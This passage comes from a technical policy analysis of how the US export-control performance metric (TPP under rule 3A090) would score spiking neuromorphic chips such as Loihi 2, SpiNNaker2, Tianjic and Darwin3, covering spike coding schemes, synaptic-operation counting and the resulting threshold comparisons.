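These uncounted updates fit the legal definition of a MAC better than the synaptic operations do. In the equations from Fono and colleagues, the chip multiplies the old potential by the leak factor β and adds the new input, which is A × B + C. An exporter could argue that, on a chip with binary spikes, only the leak circuits perform MACs. If those circuits were just fast enough to keep up with the example layer, the chip's MAC rate would be one hundredth of its rate of synaptic operations. The MAC rate could also be zero, since some neurons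 have no leak, and a chip can halve a potential by shifting its bits instead of multiplying.

The count of synaptic operations also excludes message routing. The 400 spikes in the example layer need at least 400 packets, and 4,000 deliveries if the 1,000 receiving neurons are spread over ten cores. The number of synaptic operations is the same however the neurons are distributed. TPP also ignores communication, but a GPU's arithmetic units do not need a separate message for each non-zero input.

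### Is a spike just a one-bit input?

A regulator might reply that a spiking chip can still have a TPP. On this view, a spike is a one-bit input, and adding a weight when it arrives means calculating D = 1 × B + C, so every synaptic operation would be a MAC.

The mathematics supports this reply, since Fono and colleagues write the input to a spiking neuron as a sum of weights multiplied by spikes, where each spike is zero or one. The wording of 3A090 also supports it, because the entry defines MacTOPS by a "computation" and does not require the chip to contain a multiplier. The rule would be easy to evade if a designer could avoid the score by replacing a multiplier with a switch that gives the same result for one-bit inputs.

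But the definition of bit length refers to "the inputs to the multiply operation", which seems to imply that the chip multiplies something. A core that handles binary spikes doesn't multiply. It never computes 0 × B for a silent input, and when a spike arrives it adds B directly. On this narrower reading, the chip only accumulates, and the formula doesn't count its additions.

The history of the entry can be read either way. Under the 2022 rule for spiking units, the example layer would have counted as about 8 million operations if all 1,000 inputs were included at each of the four steps. That is 20 times the number of additions at 10% firing. A commenter then objected that the industry had no consistent definition of "operations", and the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered compiling a practitioner's guide but decided to rewrite the entry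 around MACs. An exporter could argue that this removed the only words that clearly covered spiking hardware. An official could answer that the Bureau removed the special cases because it meant the new formula to apply to every chip.

The regulator's reply is probably the better reading, given the purpose of the rule, and it resolves several difficulties. Under this reading, the chip's MacTOPS is its peak rate of synaptic operations, whatever rate it achieves in use. The bit length is that of the weight, because the rule takes the wider of the two inputs. With 8-bit weights, the imaginary chip above would have a TPP of 2 × 0.16 × 8 = 2.56.

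How to compare that score with a GPU's remains unsettled. An 8-bit multiplier makes eight shifted copies of one number, keeps or drops each according to the corresponding bit of the other number, and adds up those it keeps. Adding a weight when a binary spike arrives is like handling one of those eight copies. Yet each synaptic operation would contribute as much to TPP as a full 8-bit MAC, so the spiking chip would score about eight times higher for a similar amount of arithmetic.

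Sparsity can reduce the TPP a spiking chip needs to match an ordinary dense chip. With the same weight precision, the spiking chip needs the ordinary chip's TPP multiplied by the firing rate and the number of time steps to do the same job. For the example layer, this is between 0.4 and 1.6 times the ordinary chip's TPP. For the finger-movement networks in NeuroBench, which differ slightly in size, it would be about 0.06 times. Treating every synaptic operation as a MAC gives the chip a definite score, but that score can overstate or understate what the chip can do.

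A chip's TPP would also depend heavily on the bit width of its weights. A chip built for 4-bit weights would have half the TPP of one with 8-bit weights and the same rate of synaptic operations. The bit width of the membrane potential would matter only if officials also counted the leak as an operation. *SpikeQ* (Sun, Duan and colleagues, 2026) stored both weights and potentials with 4 bits in networks that ran for four time steps. Across seven tests of image recognition and related tasks, these networks lost at most 2.59 percentage points compared with full precision.

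The exporter would be the first to decide how to read the rule. The regulations, as reproduced in August 2026 by the trade-rules website CustomsMobile, require licence applicants for AI items to state each item's total TPP and encourage them to support the calculation in a letter of explanation. But an exporter who decides that binary spikes involve no multiplication, and that the chip therefore falls below every threshold, may see no reason to apply under 3A090.

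## How much information can one spike carry?

One spike can carry several bits, because the receiving neuron can also use the spike's arrival time. A neuron that can fire at most once in 15 time steps has 16 possible outputs, including silence, which is 4 bits. An activation in a 4-bit quantised network (an ordinary neural network that stores its numbers at low precision) carries the same amount. Time coding might therefore let one simple addition replace a multi-bit multiplication. If a binary spike counts as a one-bit input, a chip's TPP depends on the width of its weights regardless of what the spikes represent, so TPP might understate the useful work the chip does.

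### One number in four codes

Suppose a neuron has to send the value 11, on a scale from 0 to 15, to 1,000 neurons in the next layer. An ordinary chip would use 1,000 MACs.

With rate coding, the neuron fires 11 times in 15 time steps. All spikes count the same, so each receiving neuron adds its weight 11 times.

In time-to-first-spike coding, the most common kind of time coding, a neuron fires at most once, and it fires earlier for larger values. In a window of 15 steps, it fires at the first step for a value of 15, at the fifth for 11 and at the last for 1, and it doesn't fire for 0.

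Binary-weighted coding needs only four steps, worth 8, 4, 2 and 1. The neuron fires at the first step because 11 is at least 8, which leaves 3. It does not fire at the second step, then fires at the third and fourth. The receiving neuron shifts its weight by the right number of binary places before each addition and gets 8 + 2 + 1 = 11 times the weight. An ordinary multiplier adds the same shifted copies all at once.

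A graded spike carries all four bits in a single message, so one step is enough.

| Code | Time steps | Spikes to send 11 | Average spikes per value | Synaptic operations to send 11 | Work at each connection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate | 15 | 11 | 7.5 | 11,000 | Addition |
| Time to first spike | 15 | 1 | 0.94 | 1,000 | Addition or MAC, depending on the design |
| Binary-weighted | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3,000 | Shift and addition |
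| Graded | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 1,000 | MAC |

The averages assume that all 16 values are equally common. In real networks zero is more common than that, which lowers all four averages.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Tradeoff Between Temporal Encoding and Nonlinear Computation*, built a language model with binary-weighted spikes. Their four-step version uses two time steps for positive values and two for negative ones, so it can represent only the seven whole numbers from −3 to 3. It averaged 76.6 on GLUE, a set of English-language comprehension tests, compared with 83.2 for BERT, the non-spiking model it imitates. A six-step version can represent 15 values and averaged 78.2. On one of the tests, the four-step model needed about half as many additions as a dense network needs MACs, but the ratio ranged from 7% to 89% across parts of the feed-forward network.

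Spiking networks can also run in a single time step. *One-Timestep is Enough* (2025) describes a spiking transformer that did this and classified 88.8% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Its neurons have several thresholds, so each presumably sends one of several levels in that step, which makes them very similar to the neurons of a quantised network.

### Where the multiplication goes

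Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, use a neuron that stores a slope as well as a potential. An arriving spike adds its weight to the slope. The potential then rises by the slope at every step, until a deadline shared by the whole layer. At the deadline,

potential = sum of weight × (deadline − arrival time)

The difference in brackets is the value that the spike encodes, so the potential equals the weighted sum that an ordinary neuron computes.

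For example, a neuron might receive the value 11 through a weight of 3 and the value 5 through a weight of 2. The first spike arrives 11 steps before the deadline and sets the slope to 3. Six steps later, the potential has reached 18, and the second spike raises the slope to 5. Over the remaining five steps, the potential gains 25 and reaches 43, which is 3 × 11 + 2 × 5.

The chip performed one addition at each connection. It waited 11 steps instead of multiplying by 11, and the neuron added its slope to its potential at each step. The number of these extra additions grows with the number of neurons rather than the number of connections, so they matter little in a large layer. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the chip needs up to a million additions at the connections and 15,000 to integrate the slopes.

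However, the waiting time roughly doubles with each extra bit of precision. A 4-bit value takes 15 steps and an 8-bit value takes 255. At 8 bits, integrating the slopes would also take 255,000 additions, a quarter as many as the connections need.

Many digital designs don't use slopes. Yan, Mao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Otters++* that conventional implementations convert each arrival time back into a number and multiply it by the weight, so each connection again needs a multiplication. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore count a full MAC for every spike in their energy model in *Matterhorn*. *Otters++* avoids the digital multiplication by using a light-sensitive transistor whose signal decays after a laser pulse. Each spike triggers a reading of the signal, and earlier spikes give stronger readings.

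Attention is harder to convert than other layers because it multiplies activations by one another, so both factors could be spike times. *Otters++* reduces one factor to a single bit, plus or minus one. Zhao, Omidi and colleagues store one as a potential and use it as if it were a weight. *Lapis* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the multiplication with a different measure of similarity, the sum of the differences between spike times.

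### What the score would register

If a regulator counts every synaptic operation as a MAC at the weight's bit length, a time-coded chip needs one counted operation per connection for each value it sends, the same as an ordinary chip. With 8-bit weights and 4-bit activations, the bit length is 8 in both cases. The time-coded chip therefore needs the same TPP for a given amount of work, even if it has no multipliers. If it decodes spike times and multiplies them by weights, it performs MACs under any reading of the rule. With the averages in the table, binary-weighted coding would need about twice the TPP of an ordinary chip that doesn't skip zeros, and rate coding would need 7.5 times as much.

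Uneven spike timing could also raise the TPP that a time-coded chip needs. Activations cluster around zero, so many spikes fall on the same few time steps, and a chip that must finish each step on schedule needs enough adders for the busiest step.

Time coding lowers the score when the weights are narrower than the activations, because TPP uses the bit length of the wider input. *Matterhorn* includes a version of BERT with 1-bit weights and 4-bit activations. The bit length would be 4 on an ordinary chip but 1 on a chip that adds weights to slopes. Time coding doesn't lower the score when weights and activations are both 4 bits wide, as in the *Matterhorn* versions of Llama 2, Meta's family of open language models.

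Otherwise the chip has to skip work, and time coding doesn't guarantee that it can. When activations can be negative, the usual code represents the lowest value by not spiking, so a zero needs a spike like almost any other number. In the BERT version, only 0.19% of such activations used the silent code. The researchers therefore used silence for zero, the most common value, and gave the lowest value its own spike time. This doesn't change the network's output. They also tried rounding values near zero to zero, which does change the output.

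| Model | What silence represents | Spikes per activation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | Lowest value | 0.60 | GLUE score 85.87 |
| BERT | Zero | 0.42 | GLUE score 85.87 |
| BERT | Zero and values one level away | 0.26 | GLUE score 84.64 |
| Llama 2 7B | Lowest value | 0.99 | Perplexity 5.74 |
| Llama 2 7B | Zero | 0.83 | Perplexity 5.74 |
| Llama 2 7B | Zero and values one level away | 0.57 | Perplexity 6.10 |
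| Llama 2 7B | Zero and values up to two levels away | 0.37 | Perplexity 13.25 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. The researchers retrained BERT after widening the silent range but did not retrain Llama, which may partly explain why Llama's performance drops steeply in the last row.

With the usual code, a time-coded chip running Llama 2 7B would need roughly 99% of a dense chip's TPP. That would fall to 83% if silence encoded zero and to 57% with the wider silent range. An ordinary chip that skipped the same zeros could save as much. The score would be far lower only if activations were much sparser or an exporter argued that additions don't count. The slope neuron would suit that argument well because it has no leak and only adds and compares.

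### Equivalence with quantised networks

After the deadline, *Otters++* converts the neuron's potential into a spike time for the next layer, using a threshold that falls at every step. Suppose one output level is worth 5 units of potential. The threshold starts at 15 × 5 = 75 and falls by 5 per step. A neuron with a potential of 43 fires at the eighth step, when the threshold reaches 40, and the next layer reads this spike as 8. A quantised neuron would divide 43 by 5 and round down, which also gives 8. If the potential is above 75, the neuron fires at once and the next layer reads 15. If the potential never reaches the threshold, the neuron does not fire and the next layer reads zero. The quantised neuron also limits its output to between 0 and 15.

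The two networks therefore compute the same function. *Matterhorn* proves a similar result for its own coding scheme, and its Llama models match the quantised originals bit for bit. For rate coding, Yan and colleagues proved in their energy-efficiency paper, which also bounded firing rates, that a neuron running for T time steps can match a quantised neuron with log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up. This holds if the neuron has no leak, uses a soft reset, and receives an input at each step that is non-negative and below the threshold. The equivalence does not automatically extend to networks that have leaks or hard resets, or that carry potentials from one input to the next.

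Even when the outputs are the same, the number of operations may differ, because a time-coded neuron sends at most one spike. Tang and colleagues therefore estimate synaptic operations in most layers as the dense count times the fraction of neurons that fire at all, without multiplying by the number of time steps.

Theoretical results also give more support for parity between spiking and ordinary networks than for the superiority of spiking ones. Fono and colleagues trace the theory to Wolfgang Maass, who in 1997 called spiking networks the third generation of neural networks. He proved that spiking networks with a single hidden layer, in which each neuron fires once, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. His proof relates spiking networks to ordinary ones with piecewise linear activation functions and doesn't limit the number of neurons.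 More recent work shows that first-spike networks with suitable weights and thresholds can reproduce any ReLU network.

Spiking neurons have an advantage on some problems. One neuron can approximate the minimum of many inputs, because a strong enough weight lets the earliest spike trigger it. To do the same, a ReLU network needs, under certain conditions, either at least as many neurons in each hidden layer as there are inputs, or a depth of at least three. But spiking networks of this class, which allow only positive weights, are inefficient at approximating sawtooth functions. None of these results implies that a spiking network could match a large language model with far fewer operations. Many of them assume continuous time, in which a spike can carry unlimited information. On a real chip, the number of values a spike can represent is limited to the length of the time window divided by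 the smallest interval the circuit can resolve.

### Time-coded transformers

Zhao, Huang and colleagues described their 2025 paper, *TTFSFormer*, as the first to focus on converting a transformer to first-spike coding. Several larger or more accurate models followed in 2026.

| Model | Test | Time-coded result | Ordinary result | Window per layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters (Zhao and colleagues) | WikiText perplexity | 26.6 | 20.4 | 1,000 ms, simulated |
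| GPT-2 XL (Zhao and colleagues) | LAMBADA accuracy | 39.4% | 51.2% | 1,000 ms, simulated |
| Llama 2 70B (*Matterhorn*) | WikiText perplexity | 3.49 | 3.49 at 4 bits | 16 steps |
| BERT (*Matterhorn*) | GLUE average | 85.87 | 87.31 | 16 steps |
| BERT (*Otters++*) | GLUE average | 84.17 | 87.31 | 15 steps |
| Vision transformer (*Lapis*) | ImageNet accuracy | 83.25% | 85.20% | 20 steps |

The Llama result is the strongest evidence that time coding can represent a large model, though it follows directly from the equivalence. The GPT-2 result is a harder test, because Zhao, Omidi and colleagues trained their network in its time-coded form from the start. It nearly matched the original GPT-2 XL on common-sense questions, averaging 49.5 against 51.6. It did much worse on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, often using something mentioned much earlier. The researchers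 attribute this to timing errors that build up over the passage. The original GPT-2 was trained on different text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time coding.

The network's activity was also not very sparse, even though each neuron fired at most once per input. In the researchers' version of BERT, neurons fired an average of 0.80 times per input, because in most parts of the network every neuron fires exactly once. The main exception was the ReLU layer, where only 7% of neurons fired.

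All these results come from simulations. The *Otters++* team built its light-sensitive transistor and measured how the signal decays, but simulated the network that would use it.

### Noise, latency and training

A lost spike does more damage when it carries more information. If one spike goes missing from a rate-coded 11, the receiving neuron reads 10. With binary-weighted coding it could read 3, and with time coding it reads zero. A time-coded spike that arrives one step late only turns 11 into 10. *Otters++* simulated the variation measured between runs of its transistor, after training the network to tolerate it. Over 20 trials the average GLUE score stayed at 84.17, although the score on one sentiment test fell from 91.97 to 90.53. The simulation varied signal strength but did not include lost spikes.

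Delays add up because each layer has to wait for the previous layer's deadline. A model with 100 sequential layers would take 1,500 steps per token at 4 bits and 25,500 at 8 bits. If each step lasted a microsecond, the 8-bit version could generate about 39 tokens per second for one user. The chip could process other users' text in the meantime, but that would not speed up the first user's answer.

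Rate coding needs as many steps as time coding for the same precision. A rate-coded layer could in principle start before the previous one finishes, but Zhao, Omidi and colleagues note that most spiking transformers don't work that way. Early conversions were slow with either code. *TMN* (2024) cites a first-spike network that took 50 steps per layer. The spiking vision transformer in *SpikeZIP-TF* (You, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used 64 steps to reach 83.82% accuracy on ImageNet.

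Time-coded networks are also difficult to train directly, because a neuron that does not fire has no spike time to adjust. *Efficiently Training Time-to-First-Spike Spiking Neural Networks from Scratch* attributes unstable training and low accuracy to sparse firing. Most of the best results avoid the problem by using the equivalent quantised network. Tang and colleagues train that network and then convert it, while *Otters++* uses the spiking network for the forward pass and calculates weight updates on the quantised one. The Llama conversions needed no further training, so those models learned all their abilities as ordinary networks.

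## What would Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2 and Tianjic score under the US formula?

None of these three chips comes close to a 3A090 threshold, the lowest of which is a TPP of 1,600. SpiNNaker2 has a TPP of about 47 and Tianjic about 12. Loihi 2 scores about 5 on the most natural reading and 139 on the most generous one. For comparison, an Nvidia H100 scores 15,840.

SpiNNaker2 and Tianjic have ordinary multipliers and run on a clock, so an exporter can count the multipliers and multiply by the clock speed. Loihi 2 has no central clock, and Intel quotes a synaptic rate for a machine of 1,152 chips. Calculating Loihi 2's score therefore takes more steps and more assumptions.

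### SpiNNaker2

Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, describe a chip with 152 small cores. Each core has an Arm processor, 128 kilobytes of memory and several accelerators, including a 16-by-4 grid of units that multiply and accumulate 8-bit numbers. The cores run at up to 300 megahertz, which gives

152 cores × 64 MACs × 300 million cycles = 2.92 trillion MACs per second

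TPP = 2 × 2.92 × 8 = 46.7

The designers' theoretical maximum of 5.837 trillion operations per second is the same rate, counting each MAC as two operations. Two neighbouring units can also join to accept a 16-bit input, which halves the rate and doubles the bit length, so the TPP stays at 46.7.

The chip reached 78% of this peak when multiplying matrices from a transformer. In fully connected layers that process one input at a time, it reached only 16 to 19%, because three of the four rows in each array were idle. The formula does not account for these losses, in this chip or in GPUs.

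Because the formula sums over all processing units, an official could include the Arm processors. If each completed one 32-bit MAC per clock cycle, they would add 2 × 0.0456 × 32 = 2.9, for a total of 49.6.

Spiking networks run mainly in software on those Arm processors. A timer wakes every core at the start of each time step, usually once per millisecond, and each core processes the spikes from the previous step before it updates its neurons.

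A core with 1,024 neurons can handle up to 12 million synaptic operations per second in this way, or about 1.8 billion for the whole chip. Each operation takes about 25 clock cycles, during which the MAC array beside the processor could complete 1,600 MACs. If an official scored only the spike processing and treated each addition as a MAC with an 8-bit weight, the TPP would be 2 × 0.0018 × 8, or about 0.03.

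Almost all of SpiNNaker2's score therefore comes from circuits that a purely spiking program can leave idle. However, *The SpiNNaker 2 Processing Element Architecture for Hybrid Digital Neuromorphic Computing* (2021) describes a prototype on which researchers also used the MAC array within a partly spiking network.

The die measures 102 square millimetres, but none of that area counts towards performance density because GlobalFoundries' 22-nanometre process is planar. So the 4,800 threshold is probably the only one that matters. Even if the whole die counted, the density would be 0.46, well below the lowest limit of 1.6.

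SpiNNaker2 also has two connections to external DRAM, each with a raw rate of 25.6 gigabits per second. Together they carry 6.4 gigabytes per second, about one five-hundredth of an H100's memory bandwidth. The software for spiking networks does not use this DRAM yet, so those networks have to fit in the cores' own memory.

### Tianjic

Tianjic, developed mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, runs ordinary and spiking networks on the same circuits. Pei, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture*, describe 156 cores that each perform 16 MACs per clock cycle at 300 megahertz. With 8-bit inputs, the score is

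156 cores × 16 MACs × 300 million cycles = 749 billion MACs per second

TPP = 2 × 0.749 × 8 = 12.0

The developers report 1.28 trillion operations per second per watt for ordinary networks and about 650 billion synaptic operations per second per watt for spiking ones. The chip does almost the same number of weight additions per second per watt in both modes. The first figure is about twice the second because it counts each MAC as two operations, so it equals 640 billion MACs per second per watt.

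*Spiking Neural Network Integrated Circuits* (2022) gives the absolute spiking rate as 608 billion synaptic operations per second at 937 milliwatts. Treating each operation as a MAC gives a TPP of 9.7. This is 81% of the 12.0 calculated from the circuit design, probably because the developers report an "effective" peak. The rule requires the theoretical maximum, so 12.0 is the better figure. Adding the two scores would count the same circuits twice.

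In spiking mode, a Tianjic core can bypass its multipliers and just add the weights if it considers only the current time step. An exporter could argue that this mode performs no MACs, but that wouldn't lower the chip's score, because it also has its ordinary mode and the exporter must report the highest result.

The argument would matter for a chip without the ordinary mode. Pei and colleagues found that supporting both modes took about 3% more core area than supporting one. A spiking-only Tianjic would therefore be almost the same size and could perform spiking work at the same rate. It would score about 12 if officials treated spikes as one-bit inputs, and would have no MacTOPS if they required a real multiplication.

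A single network can also combine the modes. When cores exchange only binary spikes, a neuron whose inputs are spread over several cores loses precision. The developers let some cores send multi-bit potentials instead, which raised accuracy on one task from 84.98% to 96.48% and increased power only from 0.397 to 0.406 watts. Such a network would be hard to classify under a rule that scored each mode separately.

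Tianjic measures 3.8 by 3.8 millimetres, or 14.4 square millimetres. It is made on a planar 28-nanometre process, so its countable area is zero, like SpiNNaker2's. If the whole die were counted, its density would be 0.83.

### Loihi 2

Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* lists up to 128 neuron cores with 192 kilobytes of memory each. The chip holds up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses. Intel makes the chip using its Intel 4 process, which has non-planar transistors, so the whole 31-square-millimetre die counts towards performance density.

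Each core has a synapse block, which does the multiplying and adding for incoming graded spikes, and a neuron block, which runs a short program for each neuron. Users can write these programs from about 18 basic instructions, including addition, multiplication and comparison. The program determines whether the neuron sends a spike and what number the spike carries.

These graded spikes make it hard to argue that the chip performs no MACs. *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha, 2026) notes that deep-learning researchers often call synaptic operations multiply-accumulates. All three researchers are affiliated with Intel, one of them jointly with a university. Loihi 2 can also send binary spikes, but an exporter cannot lower the score by choosing that less demanding mode.

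#### The rate

If a chip has no clock, its exporter has to measure or simulate the peak rate. Timcheck and colleagues measured it by connecting a group of neurons on one core to an equally large group on another and making every neuron spike at every time step. With N neurons in each group, the receiving core performs N² synaptic operations per step. For large N, these operations take up nearly all of the step, so dividing the step time by N² gives the time per operation.

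They used 1-bit weights to reduce the time spent reading memory. With 8-bit weights, memory reads could become the limit. Their model includes five processes: updating neurons, performing synaptic operations, reading weights, moving messages over the busiest link, and synchronising the cores. The slowest process sets the length of a time step, but TPP reflects only one of the five.

A rate for 8-bit weights comes from Hala Point, the machine that Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Intel (2024) states that its 1,152 chips can process more than 380 trillion 8-bit synapses per second. If each synapse processed is one MAC, then

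380 trillion ÷ 1,152 chips = 330 billion MACs per second per chip

TPP = 2 × 0.33 × 8 = 5.3

Hala Point uses 122 cores on each chip. A chip with all 128 cores running at the same speed would score 5.5.

*SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026), a simulator for estimating what large spiking networks would cost to run, assumes that each Loihi 2 core takes 0.76 nanoseconds per synaptic operation. With 128 cores, that gives 168 billion operations per second and a TPP of 2.7, about half of what Intel's figure implies. The 0.76 nanoseconds equals the first Loihi's 3.8 nanoseconds divided by the fivefold speed-up Intel reports for Loihi 2, so it may be out of date. Intel may also have counted the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. If so, correcting for this would bring the two estimates within about 3% of each other for chips with 122 cores.

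#### The bit length

The weights have at most 8 bits, but the spikes can be wider. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, describe 24-bit activations and messages of up to 32 bits. Intel also gives 32 bits as the maximum, while noting that programs typically use eight. The formula takes the wider input to the multiplication, which leads to three possible scores:

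| Spike width | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 bits, as in typical use | 5.3 | 0.17 |
| 24 bits, the activation width | 15.8 | 0.51 |
| 32 bits, the longest message | 21.1 | 0.68 |

The higher scores assume that the chip multiplies a wide spike as quickly as a narrow one. Intel gives its rate only for 8-bit synapses and does not state the spike width. If a 24-bit spike took three times as long to process, the TPP would stay at 5.3. An official using the higher bit length would therefore need a separate speed measurement.

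Users can also combine narrow weights into wider ones. Abreu and colleagues explain that two 8-bit synapses with different scaling can act as one 16-bit synapse. This doubles the bit length but takes two operations, so it does not raise the score.

#### The neuron programs

The neuron block can multiply and add too, for example to apply a leak. Intel reports 240 trillion neuron operations per second for Hala Point, or 208 billion per chip. If an official counted each of these as a 24-bit MAC, they would add 2 × 0.208 × 24 = 10.0 to the 32-bit synaptic score, for a total of 31.1. That total is almost certainly too high, because the instruction set has separate instructions for multiplication and addition, and many neuron programs do not multiply or add at every step.

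#### Memory bandwidth

Loihi 2 has a low TPP but very high internal memory bandwidth. Hala Point can move 16 petabytes per second between memory and circuits, or 13.9 terabytes per second per Loihi 2 chip, about four times an H100's DRAM bandwidth. That is roughly 42 bytes for every synaptic operation, while an H100 can read one byte from DRAM for every 295 operations. Loihi 2's arithmetic circuits are therefore much less likely to sit idle for lack of weights.

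The comparison favours Loihi 2 because a GPU also has fast on-chip memory. Each Loihi 2 chip holds only about 24 megabytes, so a large network must be split across many chips. The links between Hala Point's chips carry 5 terabytes per second in total, less than a three-thousandth of the internal bandwidth.

### Why Hala Point has several headline figures

Intel published three operation rates for Hala Point, which give very different scores. The table uses 8 bits for synapses and dense operations, and 24 bits for neuron operations.

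| Intel's figure | What it measures | TPP for the machine | TPP per chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 380 trillion synapses per second | Connections that the chips process | 6,080 | 5.3 |
| 240 trillion neuron operations per second | Work in the neuron programs | at most 11,520 | at most 10.0 |
| 20 quadrillion operations per second | Work that a chip unable to skip zeros would have needed | 160,000 | 139 |

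The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes the Neuromorphic AI Envelope with Hala Point Supercomputer* (2024) correctly describes the 20 quadrillion figure as an "equivalent". Intel's press release presents it as the speed at which Hala Point runs conventional neural networks and explains the assumptions in a footnote.

According to the footnote, the test network had 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons. Intel pruned its weights to "10:1 sparsity", so about one in ten remained. The network used sigma-delta neurons with an activation rate of 10%. These neurons send a message only when their output changes significantly, which can save a lot of computation on inputs such as video, where most of the picture stays the same between frames.

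One layer shows how the assumptions combine:

- A dense layer has 2,048 × 2,048 weights, or about 4.2 million, and needs one MAC for each.
- After pruning, about 420,000 weights remain.
- With 10% of the inputs active, the chips process about 42,000 of them.

Hala Point therefore performed one synaptic operation for every 100 MACs in the dense network. If Intel counted two operations per MAC, 20 quadrillion operations per second are 10 quadrillion dense MACs per second, and the machine performed about 100 trillion synaptic operations per second. That is roughly a quarter of its peak of 380 trillion, so the two figures are compatible.

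Intel's efficiency figure is also consistent with Hala Point's maximum power of 2,600 watts. At 15 trillion operations per second per watt, 20 quadrillion operations per second would take about 1,330 watts, about half that maximum.

The dense-equivalent rate depends on the network as much as on the machine. If Hala Point ran at its synaptic peak on a network with no zeros, it would perform 0.76 quadrillion operations per second. With the sparsity in Intel's test, where only a tenth of the weights were nonzero and a tenth of the neurons were active, the same peak would correspond to 76 quadrillion. Intel fed the network random noise, so the test measured speed but not accuracy. It gives no evidence that a network that sparse could do useful work.

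The instruction to use dense values gives 5.3, because Loihi 2 has to perform every MAC on a dense matrix. An official could still defend the larger figure by citing the presumption in favour of the maker's highest claim, but the exporter could use the footnote as good evidence against it.

The choice greatly affects any comparison with a GPU. By its synaptic rate, all of Hala Point has 38% of the TPP of one H100, and it would take about 3,000 Loihi 2 chips to match that GPU. With 24-bit spikes at full speed, the machine would have a total TPP of 18,240, slightly more than one H100. By the dense-equivalent rate, it would match ten H100s, and 114 Loihi 2 chips would match one.

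The machine totals have no direct effect under 3A090, which scores each integrated circuit separately. Hala Point's total of 6,080 exceeds the main threshold of 4,800, but the machine consists of 1,152 circuits that each score about 5.

### Darwin3 and other large machines

Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey uses a chip called Darwin3. *Brain-inspired AI for Edge Intelligence* (2026) describes its instruction set as specialised for spiking neurons and learning on the chip. Power consumption allows a rough estimate of its score. The figures from Patel and Singh work out at about 2.1 watts for each of the machine's 960 chips. If all that power went into synaptic operations at Tianjic's efficiency, then

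2.1 watts × 650 billion = about 1.35 trillion synaptic operations per second

TPP = 2 × 1.35 × 8 = about 22

The real rate in use is probably lower, because some of the power goes into communication, neuron updates and keeping circuits switched on. A theoretical peak could be higher than the rate a chip sustains at this power, but it would have to be more than 70 times higher for Darwin3 to reach 1,600. If Darwin3's connections handle only binary spikes, its exporter could also argue that the chip has no MacTOPS.

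SpiNNaker2's designers planned for much larger systems. Mayr, Höppner and Furber (2019), in *SpiNNaker 2*, set out a roadmap to a machine with 10 million cores. *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024) puts the maximum at about 65,000 chips. This limit probably comes from the 16-bit chip addresses in some messages, which can distinguish 65,536 chips. Loihi 2's network can connect up to 16,384 chips.

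| Machine | Chips | Total TPP | Number of H100s with the same TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hala Point, synaptic rate at 8 bits | 1,152 | 6,080 | 0.4 |
| Hala Point, dense-equivalent rate | 1,152 | 160,000 | 10 |
| Darwin Monkey, estimate from power | 960 | about 21,000 | 1.3 |
| SpiNNaker2 machine of Hala Point's size | 1,152 | 53,800 | 3.4 |
| Largest possible Loihi 2 network, 8 bits | 16,384 | 86,500 | 5.5 |
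| Largest planned SpiNNaker2 machine | 65,000 | 3,040,000 | 192 |

The last three rows are calculations for hypothetical machines. A SpiNNaker2 machine with 1,152 chips, as many as Hala Point, would have nearly nine times Hala Point's TPP, almost entirely because of the MAC arrays. But Hala Point would be faster on spiking networks. Its peak is 380 trillion synaptic operations per second, while the SpiNNaker2 machine would reach about 2 trillion with the software that Scholze and colleagues tested.

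### Would a larger chip reach a threshold?

These chips score low partly because they are small. An H100 has 26 times the area of Loihi 2 and 56 times that of Tianjic. But if a designer enlarged each spiking chip to the practical limit of about 858 square millimetres and kept the same performance per square millimetre, the results would still be modest:

- Loihi 2 would score 146 with 8-bit spikes, or 584 with 32-bit spikes at full speed. Adding the neuron programs would raise this to 861.
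- SpiNNaker2 would score 393.
- Tianjic would score 712.

All of these scores are below 1,600, mainly because so little of each chip does arithmetic. Loihi 2 has a performance density of 0.17, compared with 19.5 for the H100, because much of its area holds weights and neuron states. Tianjic has a higher performance density than Loihi 2 despite its much older process, which fits this explanation because it stores only about 0.7 million synapses per square millimetre, while Loihi 2 stores up to 3.9 million.

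Intel's dense-equivalent rate would change the result because it gives Loihi 2 a density of 4.5. At that density, a chip of about 357 square millimetres would reach a TPP of 1,600 and fall into the lower tier. Officials could therefore bring a larger Loihi under control only if they accepted dense-equivalent figures instead of following the instruction to use dense values.

A faster successor to Loihi 2 could come closer to the thresholds. Oh and Lee's simulator, whose Loihi 2 file has a November 2026 version number, includes parameters for Loihi and Loihi 2 but for no later Loihi chip. Intel reports that Loihi 2 performs synaptic operations up to five times as fast as the first Loihi. If a new generation repeated that gain and filled the largest practical die, it would score about 730 with 8-bit spikes and 2,190 with 24-bit spikes. Even the higher score would fall outside both tiers, because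 the TPP would be below 2,400 and the density, about 2.6, below 3.2. With 32-bit spikes at full speed, the chip would score about 2,920 and enter the lower tier.

A brain-inspired design can score much higher if it contains enough ordinary multipliers. Scholze and colleagues compare SpiNNaker2 with IBM's NorthPole, which keeps its memory beside its arithmetic but runs ordinary non-spiking networks. NorthPole performs 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, giving it a TPP of exactly 1,600. Its die measures about 800 square millimetres, so its density is only about 2 and it falls outside both tiers.

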